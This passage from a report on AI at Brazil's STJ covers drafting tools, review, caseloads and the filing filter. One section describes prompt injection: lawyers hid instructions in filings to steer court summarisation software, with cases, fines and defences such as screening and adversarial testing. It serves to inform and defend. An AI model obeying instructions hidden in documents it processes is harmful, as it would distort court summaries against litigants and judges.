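| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44%* | 18%* |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5%* | 24% |

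The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a date, an amount or an address. It helped less with tracing the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning. Six reviews involved a real defect in the chain, and students missed the defect in half of them, with or without the tool.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. With the tool, 57% of the students' rejections over the payment date were correct, compared with 41% without it. On the 11 reviews involving the most serious defects, students with the tool caught nine and those without it caught eight, a difference too small to mean much. Students using the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. They did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements.

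The results are most relevant to the STJ's admissibility checks, such as whether an appeal arrived on time or whether an agravo answers each reason the local court gave for its refusal. These checks depend largely on finding the right passage and comparing it with another, and a reviewer can confirm the answer faster than they could have found it. The results are less relevant to decisions on the merits, because no date or amount in the file can show whether the São Paulo court misread the duty to disclose loan fees, and that question of law may have good arguments on both sides.

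The Los Angeles files were also far shorter than many appeals, averaging 55 pages, and the absent defendants had filed no arguments. At the STJ the opposing party can point out errors, but its arguments also add to what the software has to summarise. The students were new to the work, and a clerk who has checked thousands of appeals may gain less from the tool. The students also used it only briefly, so the experiment cannot show whether people check less carefully after several months. Worledge and her colleagues plan a year-long study in the court itself. Their tool ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

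Worledge and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with law students that come closer to what Logos does. In one, 59 students who could use GPT-4 for drafting worked much faster, with little or no change in quality. In the other, with 206 students, software that highlighted passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Both experiments used much older models than today's, but the second suggests that the STJ should measure Logos's highlights and its case reports separately, because chambers may gain much more from one than from the other.

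If drafting with Logos saved 26% of the usual time, as the Default Assistant did on a very different task, a chambers would have to use it for 77% of its drafts to issue 25% more decisions. Some chambers may use it that much, but across the whole court, staff used Logos for a little under a quarter of decisions, which would increase output by about 6% at the same saving.

### When appeals become cheaper to write

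Lawyers and litigants can also use AI, which may create more work for courts than it saves. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, an STJ judge, warned in November 2026 that AI could overload Brazil's courts, according to Cedar News' *Ministro do STJ alerta que IA pode sobrecarregar a Justiça no Brasil* (2026).

The reason is partly financial. Suppose a party would gain R$10,000 from a successful appeal and has a one in eleven chance of winning, about the average for special appeals and agravos. The appeal is worth roughly R$909 on average, so it is not worth filing if the lawyer charges R$1,500. If AI allows the lawyer to charge R$700, the appeal becomes worth filing even though it is no stronger.

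The best filing data come from US federal trial courts. For two decades, people without a lawyer filed about 11% of civil cases there, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the share had reached 16.8% by the 2025 financial year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490, while filings by lawyers stayed fairly steady. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing a clear account of the facts is much of the work. There was hardly any increase in patent or securities cases.

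Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. It flagged only one of 800 complaints written before capable language models were available, so false alarms cannot explain the rise.

By mid-2025, cases brought or defended without a lawyer were also generating more work, averaging 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9. This increase and the larger number of cases raised the total number of these entries per court by 158%. The cases took about as long to resolve as before.

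The study is descriptive. Everyone gained access to these models at about the same time, so there was no group without AI for comparison. The timing, the types of case and the detector results make AI a likely cause of much of the increase, but the study does not establish AI's exact share.

More filings are not necessarily bad, because some of these people had good claims and couldn't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests from the same data that AI may be helping people reach court, and perhaps win. Shah and Levy saw little change in the quality of the cases. But Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting won no more often than others, and that courts dismissed them more often and earlier. Someone at the court still has to read a professional-looking complaint to find out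 whether it contains a valid claim.

The effect at the STJ may be different. A special appeal requires a lawyer, so AI cannot bring in people who file on their own, but it can let a law firm appeal every case it loses instead of choosing a few. Habeas corpus is more exposed to a rise in self-filed petitions, since anyone in Brazil can file one without a lawyer or a fee.

The court's own figures are consistent with AI increasing the number of filings but do not establish that it has. The number of cases the court received grew by 14% in 2023, when few lawyers can have been using language models routinely, and by about 5% in each of the next two years. In the first half of 2026 it was almost 25,000 higher than a year earlier, a rise of more than 10%. To check whether the growth comes from filings with AI text, the STJ could run a detector on a random sample of petitions from each year since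 2020, as Shah and Levy did. If the number of cases kept rising by 10% a year, the increase would cancel out a 25% gain in output in less than two and a half years.

### More judges or fewer appeals

AI drafting and temporary judges have the same limitation, which is that both bring more drafts to the same 33 judges at the STJ. If a judge signs 25% more decisions in the same working hours, the time for each falls by 20%. To give judges more time per appeal, a country has to appoint more of them or send them fewer cases. Eight more judges at the STJ would allow about a quarter more time for each decision, as would a 20% cut in the number of decisions.

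Brazil's constitution sets 33 as the minimum number of STJ judges, so Congress could add some without amending it. But adding eight would not bring the workload close to that of the French courts. At its present volume, the STJ would need more than 7,000 judges to get down to 100 decisions per judge a year. Consistent rulings are also harder to maintain in a larger court. The STJ's six panels already disagree, and every additional panel creates more chances for the kind of conflicting rulings the court exists to resolve.

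Congress limited access to special appeals in August 2026. Under Law 15.484, anyone who files one must explain, in a separate section, why its question of federal law matters economically, politically, socially or legally beyond the parties. The requirement has applied since 3 September 2026, according to Migalhas.

The STJ can refuse an appeal for lack of relevance only if two-thirds of the members of the deciding body agree. That means four of the five members of a panel, or seven of the ten members of a section. The law presumes relevance in criminal prosecutions, cases of misconduct in public office, cases that could bar someone from standing for election, and claims worth more than 500 times the monthly minimum wage. It also presumes relevance when the lower court contradicted the STJ's dominant case law.

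Refusing to hear a legal question can save a court far more work than drafting decisions faster. Correio Braziliense (2026) reports that once the STJ finds a question irrelevant, suspended appeals on it fail automatically and the presidents of the lower courts must block later ones. If 2,000 appeals a year raise the same question, a tool that cuts drafting time by a quarter still leaves the court with 2,000 drafts to finish and sign. If the court instead finds the question irrelevant, the judges make that decision once, although some parties will dispute whether their appeals raise it.

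The filter leaves much of the workload untouched, however, because criminal appeals, one of the fastest-growing parts of the caseload, are presumed relevant, and habeas corpus is exempt. Agravos will also continue to arrive when local courts refuse appeals for other reasons. In *A relevância da questão de direito federal infraconstitucional* (2026), a study for Brazil's Senate, Frederico points out that the STJ covers almost all of federal law, which means that many more questions may qualify as relevant there than at the STF. The law also makes the STJ's rulings in these appeals binding on other courts, and Frederico expects this to reduce the role of the repetitive procedure. It is too early to measure the filter's effect on the court's caseload.

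The bank customer could probably pass the filter, because the duty to disclose loan fees affects millions of contracts, but someone with an unusual private dispute might not, even if the local court clearly made a mistake. The filter can also leave similar cases with different outcomes. If São Paulo's court allows a certain charge, Bahia's forbids it, and the STJ decides that the question lacks relevance, both rulings will stand.

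## Hidden instructions to court software in lawyers' filings

When court staff use a language model to summarise an appeal, most of the text it processes comes from the parties, who each want a particular result. In 2026 Brazilian courts began to find instructions in filings that were hidden from human readers and meant to steer the output of software that processes the filings. This technique is called prompt injection.

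### How a model can mistake a filing for a command

A language model receives the court's command, such as "Write the report of this appeal", and the filing as one sequence of text, and generates its answer from all of it. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), a ruling by its full council, identifies this shared stream of instructions and data as the source of the weakness. Developers train models to follow the user's command and treat documents as material to work on. Training makes confusion between the two rarer, but this learned behavior can fail, so a passage in a filing that resembles a command may still change the answer.

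A program can read text in a file that a person looking at the page cannot see. Electronic documents often include such text, usually for harmless reasons. A scanned petition, for example, may contain an invisible transcript that makes it searchable.

Classifiers such as VICTOR are less exposed. They have no instructions to override, although any text they process can affect their scores.

If a hidden instruction in the bank's reply made the model play down the loan customer's argument about disclosure, the summary might present her appeal as a dispute over evidence. A staff member who had read the appeal would probably notice, but one who relied on the summary could give the judge a draft based on it.

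### From a labour court to the top courts

On 13 May 2026, the STJ's technology committee discussed a case in the news about hidden commands in documents, according to the STJ's minutes, which do not identify the case. In one early discovery, a tool called Galileu found hidden commands in the petition that opened a lawsuit at a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará. The tool raised an alert and blocked the suspicious text, and the judge also checked the document. A few days after the news of that case, the STJ announced that it had found such petitions in its own files and would map them with a view to sanctions.

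*CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições* (Macia, 2026) describes a case from Pará, possibly the same one, in which the hidden text was meant to weaken the reply to the lawsuit. The opposing lawyer writes that reply, so the likely target was the opponent's software rather than the court's.

The CNJ unanimously approved guidance for the country's courts on 9 June. *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (CNJ, 2026) proposes measures rather than imposing them and recommends starting with the most exposed systems. It warns that demanding everything at once could produce compliance only on paper. On the same day, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reported cases in São Paulo, Pará and Paraíba. The headline quoted a warning that these were only the tip of the iceberg.

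The STF found its first case of hidden instructions in September, using a detection tool that its technology staff had built, according to iG (2026). The appeal concerned racial quotas in hiring by the public prosecutors' office of Minas Gerais. The court's technology office alerted the chambers of the rapporteur, Justice Cristiano Zanin. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, reports that one filing contained the same hidden passage twice, with more than 400 words of argument for the lawyer's client and a suggested outcome.

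The First Panel opened an online vote on 25 September. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine the lawyer two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Zanin also referred the matter to the bar association and federal prosecutors, and said he does not use AI in his analyses.

Those two votes, cast on the first day, did not settle the matter, because an STF panel can have five members. The final result is unclear. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, mentions the case on 1 October but refers only to the investigation Zanin had ordered.

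Pontes mainly discusses a second STF case. On 30 September Moraes, acting alone, fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden command in a petition. The lawyer's client was accused in connection with the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings. The court's technical staff classified the text as a possible attempt to get round the software's safeguards or override its instructions. The lawyer denied inserting the command and said a colleague had given him the finished document to file.

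*STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the STJ's count of filings with hidden instructions reached at least 40 in November. If each belonged to a different case and all arrived within a year, that would be about one case in 12,700. The true rate could be much higher, because the count includes only what the court found. Luis Felipe Salomão, an STJ judge, told Bonin that all the systems used in daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. The 40 filings are evidence that the barriers catch some hidden instructions, but they can't be used to estimate how many get through.

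### Whether hidden text has changed a decision

None of these reports identifies a decision that a hidden instruction influenced. In Parauapebas the software blocked the text, and in the first STF case the alert reached Zanin's chambers before the panel voted on the fine.

This is only weak reassurance, because a successful instruction would leave an ordinary-looking summary that nobody would have reason to report. STJ staff had been drafting with Logos for more than a year when the court announced its first discoveries. Zanin's statement also covers only his own analyses. The STF sorts appeals with other tools and summarises some with MARIA, so software may process a filing before a judge considers it.

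The STJ could test the 40 filings directly. For each one, it could run the usual staff command several times on the complete file and several times on a copy without the hidden text, since a model's answers vary. Lawyers who did not know which version each summary came from could compare the results. If the differences between versions were no larger than those between repeated runs on the same version, the instruction probably had little effect. If the two sets of summaries clearly differed and the court had already decided the case, someone should read the file again from the beginning.

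### Screening documents and limiting the software

According to the CNJ, protection should start when a document enters the system. Before the language model receives the file, a separate program splits the text a person would normally see from anything hidden or unusual. The model works from the visible text. The program keeps the rest and records its location and the reason for setting it aside, because silently deleting it would destroy evidence.

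One way to separate the two is to compare what the software extracts with what a person sees. A program can turn each page into an image, run text recognition on it and check the result against the text stored in the file. This takes a lot of computing. If STJ files were as long as the STF appeals in the VICTOR data, about 100 pages each, a year's new cases would total about 50 million pages. Poor scans also cause recognition errors, so a badly copied petition could trigger a false alarm.

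False alarms matter because real cases seem to be rare. Suppose 50 filings in 500,000 contain a hidden instruction, and the screen catches 49 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the other filings. Fewer than one in ten of its about 550 alerts would be genuine, so a person has to look at the flagged passage before anyone accuses a lawyer.

Screening for hidden text misses visible instructions. To guard against those, courts need software that treats the whole filing as data by marking it as material from a party and restricting what the model can do with it. The CNJ suggests fixed formats for answers. A summary tool, for example, would fill in the facts, requests, legal grounds, disputed points and uncertainties, with a page reference for each. An unsupported conclusion is easier to notice in this format than in free text, although the model could still leave out an argument.

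Courts can also check the model's output. The CNJ recommends blocking or flagging confidential data and, in tools meant only to summarise, phrases that sound like a ruling. The second check is of little use for Logos, which staff use to draft rulings. The CNJ concedes that output filters are better at stopping leaks than subtle manipulation.

Human reading is the remaining defence, but the guidance says that without training, source references and warnings about suspicious passages, human review may become a formality, especially in courts with many cases. STJ staff could at least read the parties' main filings themselves whenever the screen raises an alert, and in a random sample of other cases. The sample would also help the court estimate what its screen misses.

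The CNJ also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers submit documents with planted instructions and see how the system responds. It warns that tests that are too short can create a false sense of security. If the STJ published the share of planted instructions that its barriers stopped, outsiders could judge Salomão's assurance.

### Fining the lawyer or the client

When software detects hidden instructions, the CNJ advises courts to record the detection in the case file, along with which document contained the instructions and what the software did with them. Otherwise, the other side would not know that its opponent had tried to influence the summary. The guidance leaves any penalty to the judge, and the results have differed widely. The table includes Macia's examples from June and one from PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

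| Court | Reported penalty | Who was penalised |
|---|---|---|
| STF, first case (two votes) | R$3,242 | Lawyer |
| STF, second case | R$5,000 | Lawyer |
| Minas Gerais | More than R$8,000 | Client |
| Campinas, São Paulo | Ten minimum wages (R$16,210) | Not specified |
| Sousa, Paraíba | R$32,800 in total | Lawyer |
| Pará | Fine and suspension from practice | Lawyer |

The largest fine is ten times the smallest, which the country's highest court imposed. Some of the gap may reflect the facts or the sums at stake, but lawyers can hardly predict the penalty from these cases.

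Moraes treated the hidden command as an act against the dignity of justice, a category in Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. He cited the duties to state the facts truthfully, not to obstruct the execution of court decisions and not to alter disputed facts or property unlawfully. But the article on these duties exempts lawyers from its fines and requires the judge to refer their misconduct to the bar, so a fined lawyer has an obvious ground for appeal. Judges can reply that the exemption protects vigorous advocacy, which does not include secretly instructing the court's software, although the text makes no such distinction.

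Referral to the bar avoids this problem and can lead to a heavier penalty, since losing the right to practise for a few months would cost most lawyers far more than R$3,242. The bar's Rondônia branch provisionally suspended a lawyer in June, before it had received the court's formal notice, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The branch's council still had to confirm the decision.

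Intent can be hard to establish. CIJMG (2026), a technical note from the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre, distinguishes hidden commands from negligent AI errors such as invented precedents, and describes the commands as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. That is fair for whoever wrote the command, but the person who signed the filing may not have known about it, because lawyers reuse one another's petitions and invisible text can be copied with the rest. According to Terra's *Moraes multa advogado de réu do 8/01 por "prompt oculto"* (2026), Moraes rejected the second lawyer's explanation and held him solely responsible because he alone had signed. Responsibility based on the signature gives lawyers a reason to check what they file, but it is a weak basis for a criminal charge of fraud, which requires intent.

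The client is usually the wrong person to punish. Few clients could find a hidden passage in their lawyer's filing, and the lawyer in the first STF case said his client didn't know about it. A fine would be fair if the client asked for the passage or approved it. Otherwise, fining the client, as the court in Minas Gerais did, leaves the client to recover the money from the lawyer.

Dismissing an appeal over a hidden passage would be harsher still. It would decide a legal question as punishment, when the court could remove the advantage by setting the passage aside and having a person read the rest. Supporters could argue that clients already bear the consequences of their lawyers' mistakes, since even a strong appeal fails if filed a day late, and that the tactic will continue as long as clients risk nothing. But a late appeal fails because it does not meet a condition for being heard, whereas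 a hidden passage does not change the strength of the visible arguments. In the second case, Moraes ordered the client to comply immediately with a settlement, but the client had already agreed to it with prosecutors.

### The first lawyer's defence

The lawyer in the quota case admitted the tactic. According to Macia, he took personal responsibility and called it improper, but said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his client's point.

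His client, a Black civil servant, had obtained the post through a racial quota, ahead of a candidate from the general list. The Minas Gerais courts annulled her appointment, finding that the vacancy had been reserved for a person with a disability and that, because no such candidate had qualified, the competition rules assigned it to the general list. So the courts gave reasons on the central dispute, though they may not have addressed a particular argument. The ruling came from a small-claims appeal panel, and the STJ does not hear special appeals from those panels, so an extraordinary appeal to the STF was nearly her last chance.

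His complaint is believable given the courts' caseload, and a lawyer who suspects that only software will read an appeal has some reason to write for the software. But he could lawfully have asked the lower court to correct the omission, complained to the STF about missing reasons, or put the neglected argument under a clear heading at the start of the appeal. He could have argued most of what he hid openly. Hiding it also prevented the rival candidate from seeing and answering it.

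## Whether judges still decide when they review machine drafts

Courts that use drafting software assure litigants that a judge reviews and signs every decision. The signature makes a draft official even if the judge has read only its last line, so how far litigants can rely on this assurance depends on what the judge does before signing.

### What it takes to decide an appeal

A judge who decides an appeal has to know what the appellant is arguing. If the judge knows only that the bank customer "disputes the terms of her loan", the judge has never come across her argument about the duty to disclose fees and so can't have rejected it.

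The judge must also be able to reach a different result from the draft's. Every judge has the legal power to change a draft, but to use it, a judge needs enough information to see why the customer might win and enough time to act on that. If signing a refusal takes a minute and sending it back takes the chambers half an hour, a judge with a hundred more drafts waiting has a strong reason to sign.

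Finally, the judge has to adopt the reasons as their own. Someone else can write them, as a lawyer writes a contract for a client, but the judge must understand them and be willing to defend them. Otherwise, the judge can sign a decision containing several pages of reasons that nobody holds. A fair test is whether the judge could explain to the customer's lawyer why the disclosure argument failed. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, calls the duty to give reasons an essential part of the rule of law and the right to a fair trial.

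In *O Algoritmo e a Toga*, the Brazilian labour judge Maranhão (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which judges direct, revise and finish the whole text and keep intellectual control throughout. In his view, a decision that cites a non-existent precedent reflects badly on the judge rather than on the technology. Few STJ judges could meet that standard in the five or six minutes they have for an average appeal.

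Some appeals need little review. A judge who checks the two dates that show an appeal was filed late has decided it, even if the check takes well under a minute. The difficulty is appeals that look equally simple in the draft but are not.

### How many wrong drafts a judge would sign

The number of wrong decisions that judges sign equals the number of drafts, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong drafts that reviewers miss. STJ staff had drafted 261,117 decisions with Logos by the end of June 2026. If 3% of those drafts reached the wrong result and reviewers caught 60% of the wrong ones, the judges signed about 3,100 wrong decisions. Both percentages are illustrative, since the court has published neither. The table shows the results for other percentages.

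| Share of drafts that are wrong | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,828 | 1,044 | 261 |
| 3% | 5,483 | 3,133 | 783 |
| 10% | 18,278 | 10,445 | 2,611 |

Staff also make mistakes when they draft without AI, so these totals don't measure the harm that Logos caused. Suppose unaided staff get 3% of drafts wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 1.2% of signed decisions wrong. If AI halves the error rate in drafts to 1.5%, but reviewers come to trust the cleaner drafts and catch only 20% of the errors, 1.2% of signed decisions are still wrong. A court that tests only its software would record a large improvement even though its signed decisions were wrong just as often.

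The share of wrong drafts caught also includes those caught by anyone who checks them, not just the judge. If staff catch half of the wrong drafts and the judge catches a fifth of the rest, together they catch 60%, but the judge catches only 10% of the total.

Careful checking takes more time than the judges have. In the Los Angeles study of default judgments, Worledge and colleagues had research assistants audit debt cases against detailed guidelines, which took an average of 14.1 minutes a case. At that pace, checking every Logos draft would have taken each of the STJ's 33 judges about 1,860 hours, or roughly three-quarters of their working time between the launch and June 2026. Those drafts accounted for less than a quarter of the court's decisions.

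### How suggestions affect judges

Two known tendencies could lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on a later judgment, even when the person judging knows that the number or answer is irrelevant.

Experience on the bench doesn't remove anchoring. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* discusses an experiment in which legal experts threw dice before choosing a sentence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists more studies of anchoring in legal decisions, as well as studies of confirmation bias, the habit of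 favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Anchoring experiments typically use numbers, such as a prison sentence or a sum of damages, so they can't show how strongly a written draft influences a judge. A draft may well have more influence than a dice throw, because a draft comes with reasons and is usually right. People may also defer more to software than to a colleague. Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* cites experiments from 2019 in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Those experiments predate today's language models, and familiarity could have strengthened or weakened the effect since then.

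The best recent evidence on judges who use AI in their work comes from Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani rulings and statutes before it answers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and training in its use, 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

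In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for an explanation of law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing, editing or formatting it. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as working out the right decision, or writing the reasoning or an order with little guidance. Some judges evidently do ask a machine to decide, but these are shares of prompts rather than rulings, and a judge may have asked for an opinion and then rejected it.

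Training changed how the judges used JudgeGPT. Those trained on it sent about 212 more prompts each than judges without access. Judges who had access but took only the general course sent about 25 more. The judges trained on JudgeGPT used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for the open-ended legal questions their instructors had warned about. They also seemed more likely to make the decision themselves and then ask the assistant to carry it out. Their course named particular tasks to prefer and to avoid, and general advice to be careful might not have had the same effect.

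At the median share of trained judges, a district resolved 6.3% more cases, while appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, possibly by chance. Like the STJ's upheld rate, the appeal rate is a weak measure of accuracy, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model to compare opinions from before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and the full training, and in 42% for the group without access. Two Pakistani lawyers labelled a sample to validate this method, which assesses the quality of an opinion but not whether the right party won.

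### Explanations, checklists and wrong advice

The Pakistani trial did not deliberately give judges wrong suggestions, so it can't measure automation bias. The Los Angeles experiment comes closer, because its law students saw some wrong recommendations and accepted a minority of them. It did not compare kinds of explanation, but Worledge and colleagues designed their tool around earlier research that did. In that research, free-form explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while explanations that users could check against evidence reduced the problem.

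A Logos draft is mostly free-form explanation. If the earlier findings apply to judges, a judge could be more likely to accept a wrong refusal when the draft gives several fluent paragraphs on why the customer's appeal fails than when it only recommends refusal. A link to the page of the customer's contract that lists the fee would help the judge more than another paragraph.

Time and a checklist may matter as much as the software. Without the tool, the students still caught most of the serious defects, while the court had caught none in its random sample. The students had more time per case and an explicit list of requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks. The numbers are very small and the cases differ, but any court could afford to try a printed checklist.

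A pathology experiment offers a good way to measure the effect of wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first on their own and then with an AI suggestion. The researchers counted automation bias only when the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off and both the AI's suggestion and the participant's final estimate were on the wrong side. This separates people the AI misled from people who would have been wrong anyway.

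One measure of anchoring divides how far a participant moved toward the AI's figure by that distance plus the distance remaining. Someone who first says 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 points and stopped 10 short, so the score is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. A court could measure automation bias the same way if staff recorded their own result before seeing the machine's draft.

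### A language model decides the judges' cases

A draft's influence matters most when the model would decide the case differently from the judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. In that case, a trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes, and he argued that the prosecution had to prove he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

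The experiment had four versions. In two, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other two, he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. For each defendant, the precedent supported the conviction in one version and reversal in the other. The model decided each version 25 times. It could not process all the documents at once, so it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

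The judges differed most from the students and GPT-4o when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent supported convicting him. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 91% of the students and 40% of the judges upheld it. Across the four versions, sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent had no measurable effect. The students and the model followed precedent, and sympathy had little effect on their decisions. When Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, the results of 12 of 14 reruns were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy did affect the decisions of some newer models, though not consistently.

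None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o never gave reasons that contradicted its result. Some judgments that people write themselves are open to the same objection that critics often make to machine drafts, that the reasons given are not the real basis for the decision.

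In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) followed up with a more ordinary question about which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas capped the injured woman's damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000. A newer model, GPT-5, chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case chose correctly 52% of the time. They applied the cap in 31% of decisions, although the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that some of them wanted the woman to receive full compensation.

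### Why stricter is not necessarily better

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that the model is the better judge, partly because there is no agreed standard for choosing between it and a human judge. Formalists believe that judges should apply the law as it stands. Legal realists believe that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. If a judge avoids an unjust cap, formalists would call that an error, while realists might think the judge did the job well.

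They also argue that if following precedent made GPT-4o the better judge, law students would be better than professional judges, which few people believe. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a student can apply one precedent more faithfully than a judge and still be much worse at assessing evidence, handling lawyers or foreseeing how a ruling will affect later cases. GPT-4o's resemblance to students is a reason for caution, but it can't show whether GPT-4o or the judges decided this appeal correctly.

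The design also leaves room for doubt. In the war crimes case, the precedent was persuasive, not binding, so the judges could disagree with it, and a defendant's remorse might be relevant to his intent. In the accident case, one of the two legal tests was a flexible standard, so some apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) has a similar problem because it used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, which is good evidence of consistency. But typical sentences score best on this benchmark, and a judge who was lenient for a good reason is scored as inaccurate.

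Brazilian law often demands strict adherence to precedent, since lower courts must follow rulings in repetitive appeals. A formalist drafter suits those cases and late filings, but it is less suited to an appeal in which a good judge would find that the precedent doesn't fit. If models drafting for the STJ behave as they did in these experiments, such an appeal will tend to reach the judge with the strict answer already written, and the facts that call for an exception may be in the case file but not in the draft.

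### Judges have long signed other people's drafts

The best defence of drafting tools is that judges in busy courts were signing other people's drafts long before language models existed. On this argument, if signing a clerk's draft counts as deciding, signing a draft the clerk prepared with Logos should count too.

Ehrlich, a lawyer, writes in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) that AI can already draft rulings competently and that overburdened courts will probably find it irresistible.

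The defence is right to compare AI drafts with drafts that tired people wrote in a hurry, rather than with the work of judges who read every file. Critics have three replies, about questioning, duties and shared errors.

If a clerk's draft does not address the fee clause in the customer's contract, the judge can ask why, and a clerk who has read the file can answer, admit to a doubt or look again. A judge can question a language model too, but Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. Defenders can respond that the STJ still has a staff member between the model and the judge, but this only helps if she has read the appeal. If she knows it only through a summary that Logos wrote, her answer will come from the same summary as the draft, and the judge may have no one to rely on who has read the file.

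Court staff must be impartial and keep confidences, and they can lose their jobs if they don't, whereas software faces no such penalty. As defenders of AI drafting point out, staff keep these duties whatever tool they use, and Brazil's rules treat careless review as misconduct. But staff who remain fully responsible can still pay less attention. They now mainly check text instead of writing it, and a gap is easier to miss in someone else's fluent paragraph than in one they are writing themselves.

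**A shared model repeats the same errors in every chambers.** The court's roughly 1,250 chambers staff make different mistakes, so a colleague in another office has a fair chance of catching them. If each of a panel's five chambers independently had a 40% chance of missing an argument, all five would miss it about 1% of the time. If all five relied on the same summary, and it had a 40% chance of omitting the argument, the whole panel would miss it 40% of the time.

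The example exaggerates how independent panels used to be, because the other judges often relied on the rapporteur's account. Chambers also shared templates, and a repeated error is easier to correct once someone finds it. This reply is still the hardest to answer, because a court can require staff to read the file and discipline those who don't, but neither step stops a shared model from making the same mistakes across chambers. Switching some chambers to another model would help only partly, since different models tended to choose the same wrong answers in the Colombian test.

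### Forms of review that could work at volume

Since the judges can't read every file, the court has to choose where close reading would help most. At the pace so far, staff draft about 184,000 decisions a year with Logos, or some 5,600 per judge. The table estimates how much time four kinds of review would take, based on assumed times per case.

| Form of review | Example | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
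| Deciding before seeing the draft | Staff spend 5 minutes on each case noting a provisional result and the main reason | 12 hours per staff member |
| Random full readings | Judges read 1% of the files in full, at 30 minutes each | 28 hours per judge |
| Second independent draft | Staff in another chambers redraft 1% of the cases, at 2 hours each | 3 hours per staff member |
| Extra time for liberty cases | Criminal-law judges spend 5 more minutes on each case that starts in the STJ, most of them habeas corpus petitions | 955 hours per criminal-law judge |

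Noting a result before seeing the machine draft is practical in a busy court if staff do it. This keeps the draft from supplying the initial answer and gives the court a record of how often people change their minds after reading the draft. *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, an essay addressed to judges, warns that AI can close off critical thinking if a judge turns to it before reviewing the record and hearing the arguments. But people cling to their own first answers too, so after noting a result, staff could ask the model for the best argument against it before requesting a draft.

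A Dutch criminal court has tried this order of work on a small scale. According to Advocatie, judges in Rotterdam used AI to structure and word the reasons for a sentence, but weighed the factors and made the decision themselves. The judges and a court lawyer checked the AI's suggestions, changed them where necessary, and kept privacy-sensitive information out of the software. This division of labour is sensible, but the trial was too limited to show whether the AI's wording influenced anyone, and it involved far fewer cases than the STJ handles.

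If judges read a random sample of files in full, they would catch few errors directly, but the court could estimate how many there are. A 1% sample is about 1,840 files a year. If 1.2% of signed decisions were wrong, as in the earlier example, the judges would find around 22 wrong decisions in the sample. Someone outside the chambers should draw the sample, and staff should not know in advance which files it includes.

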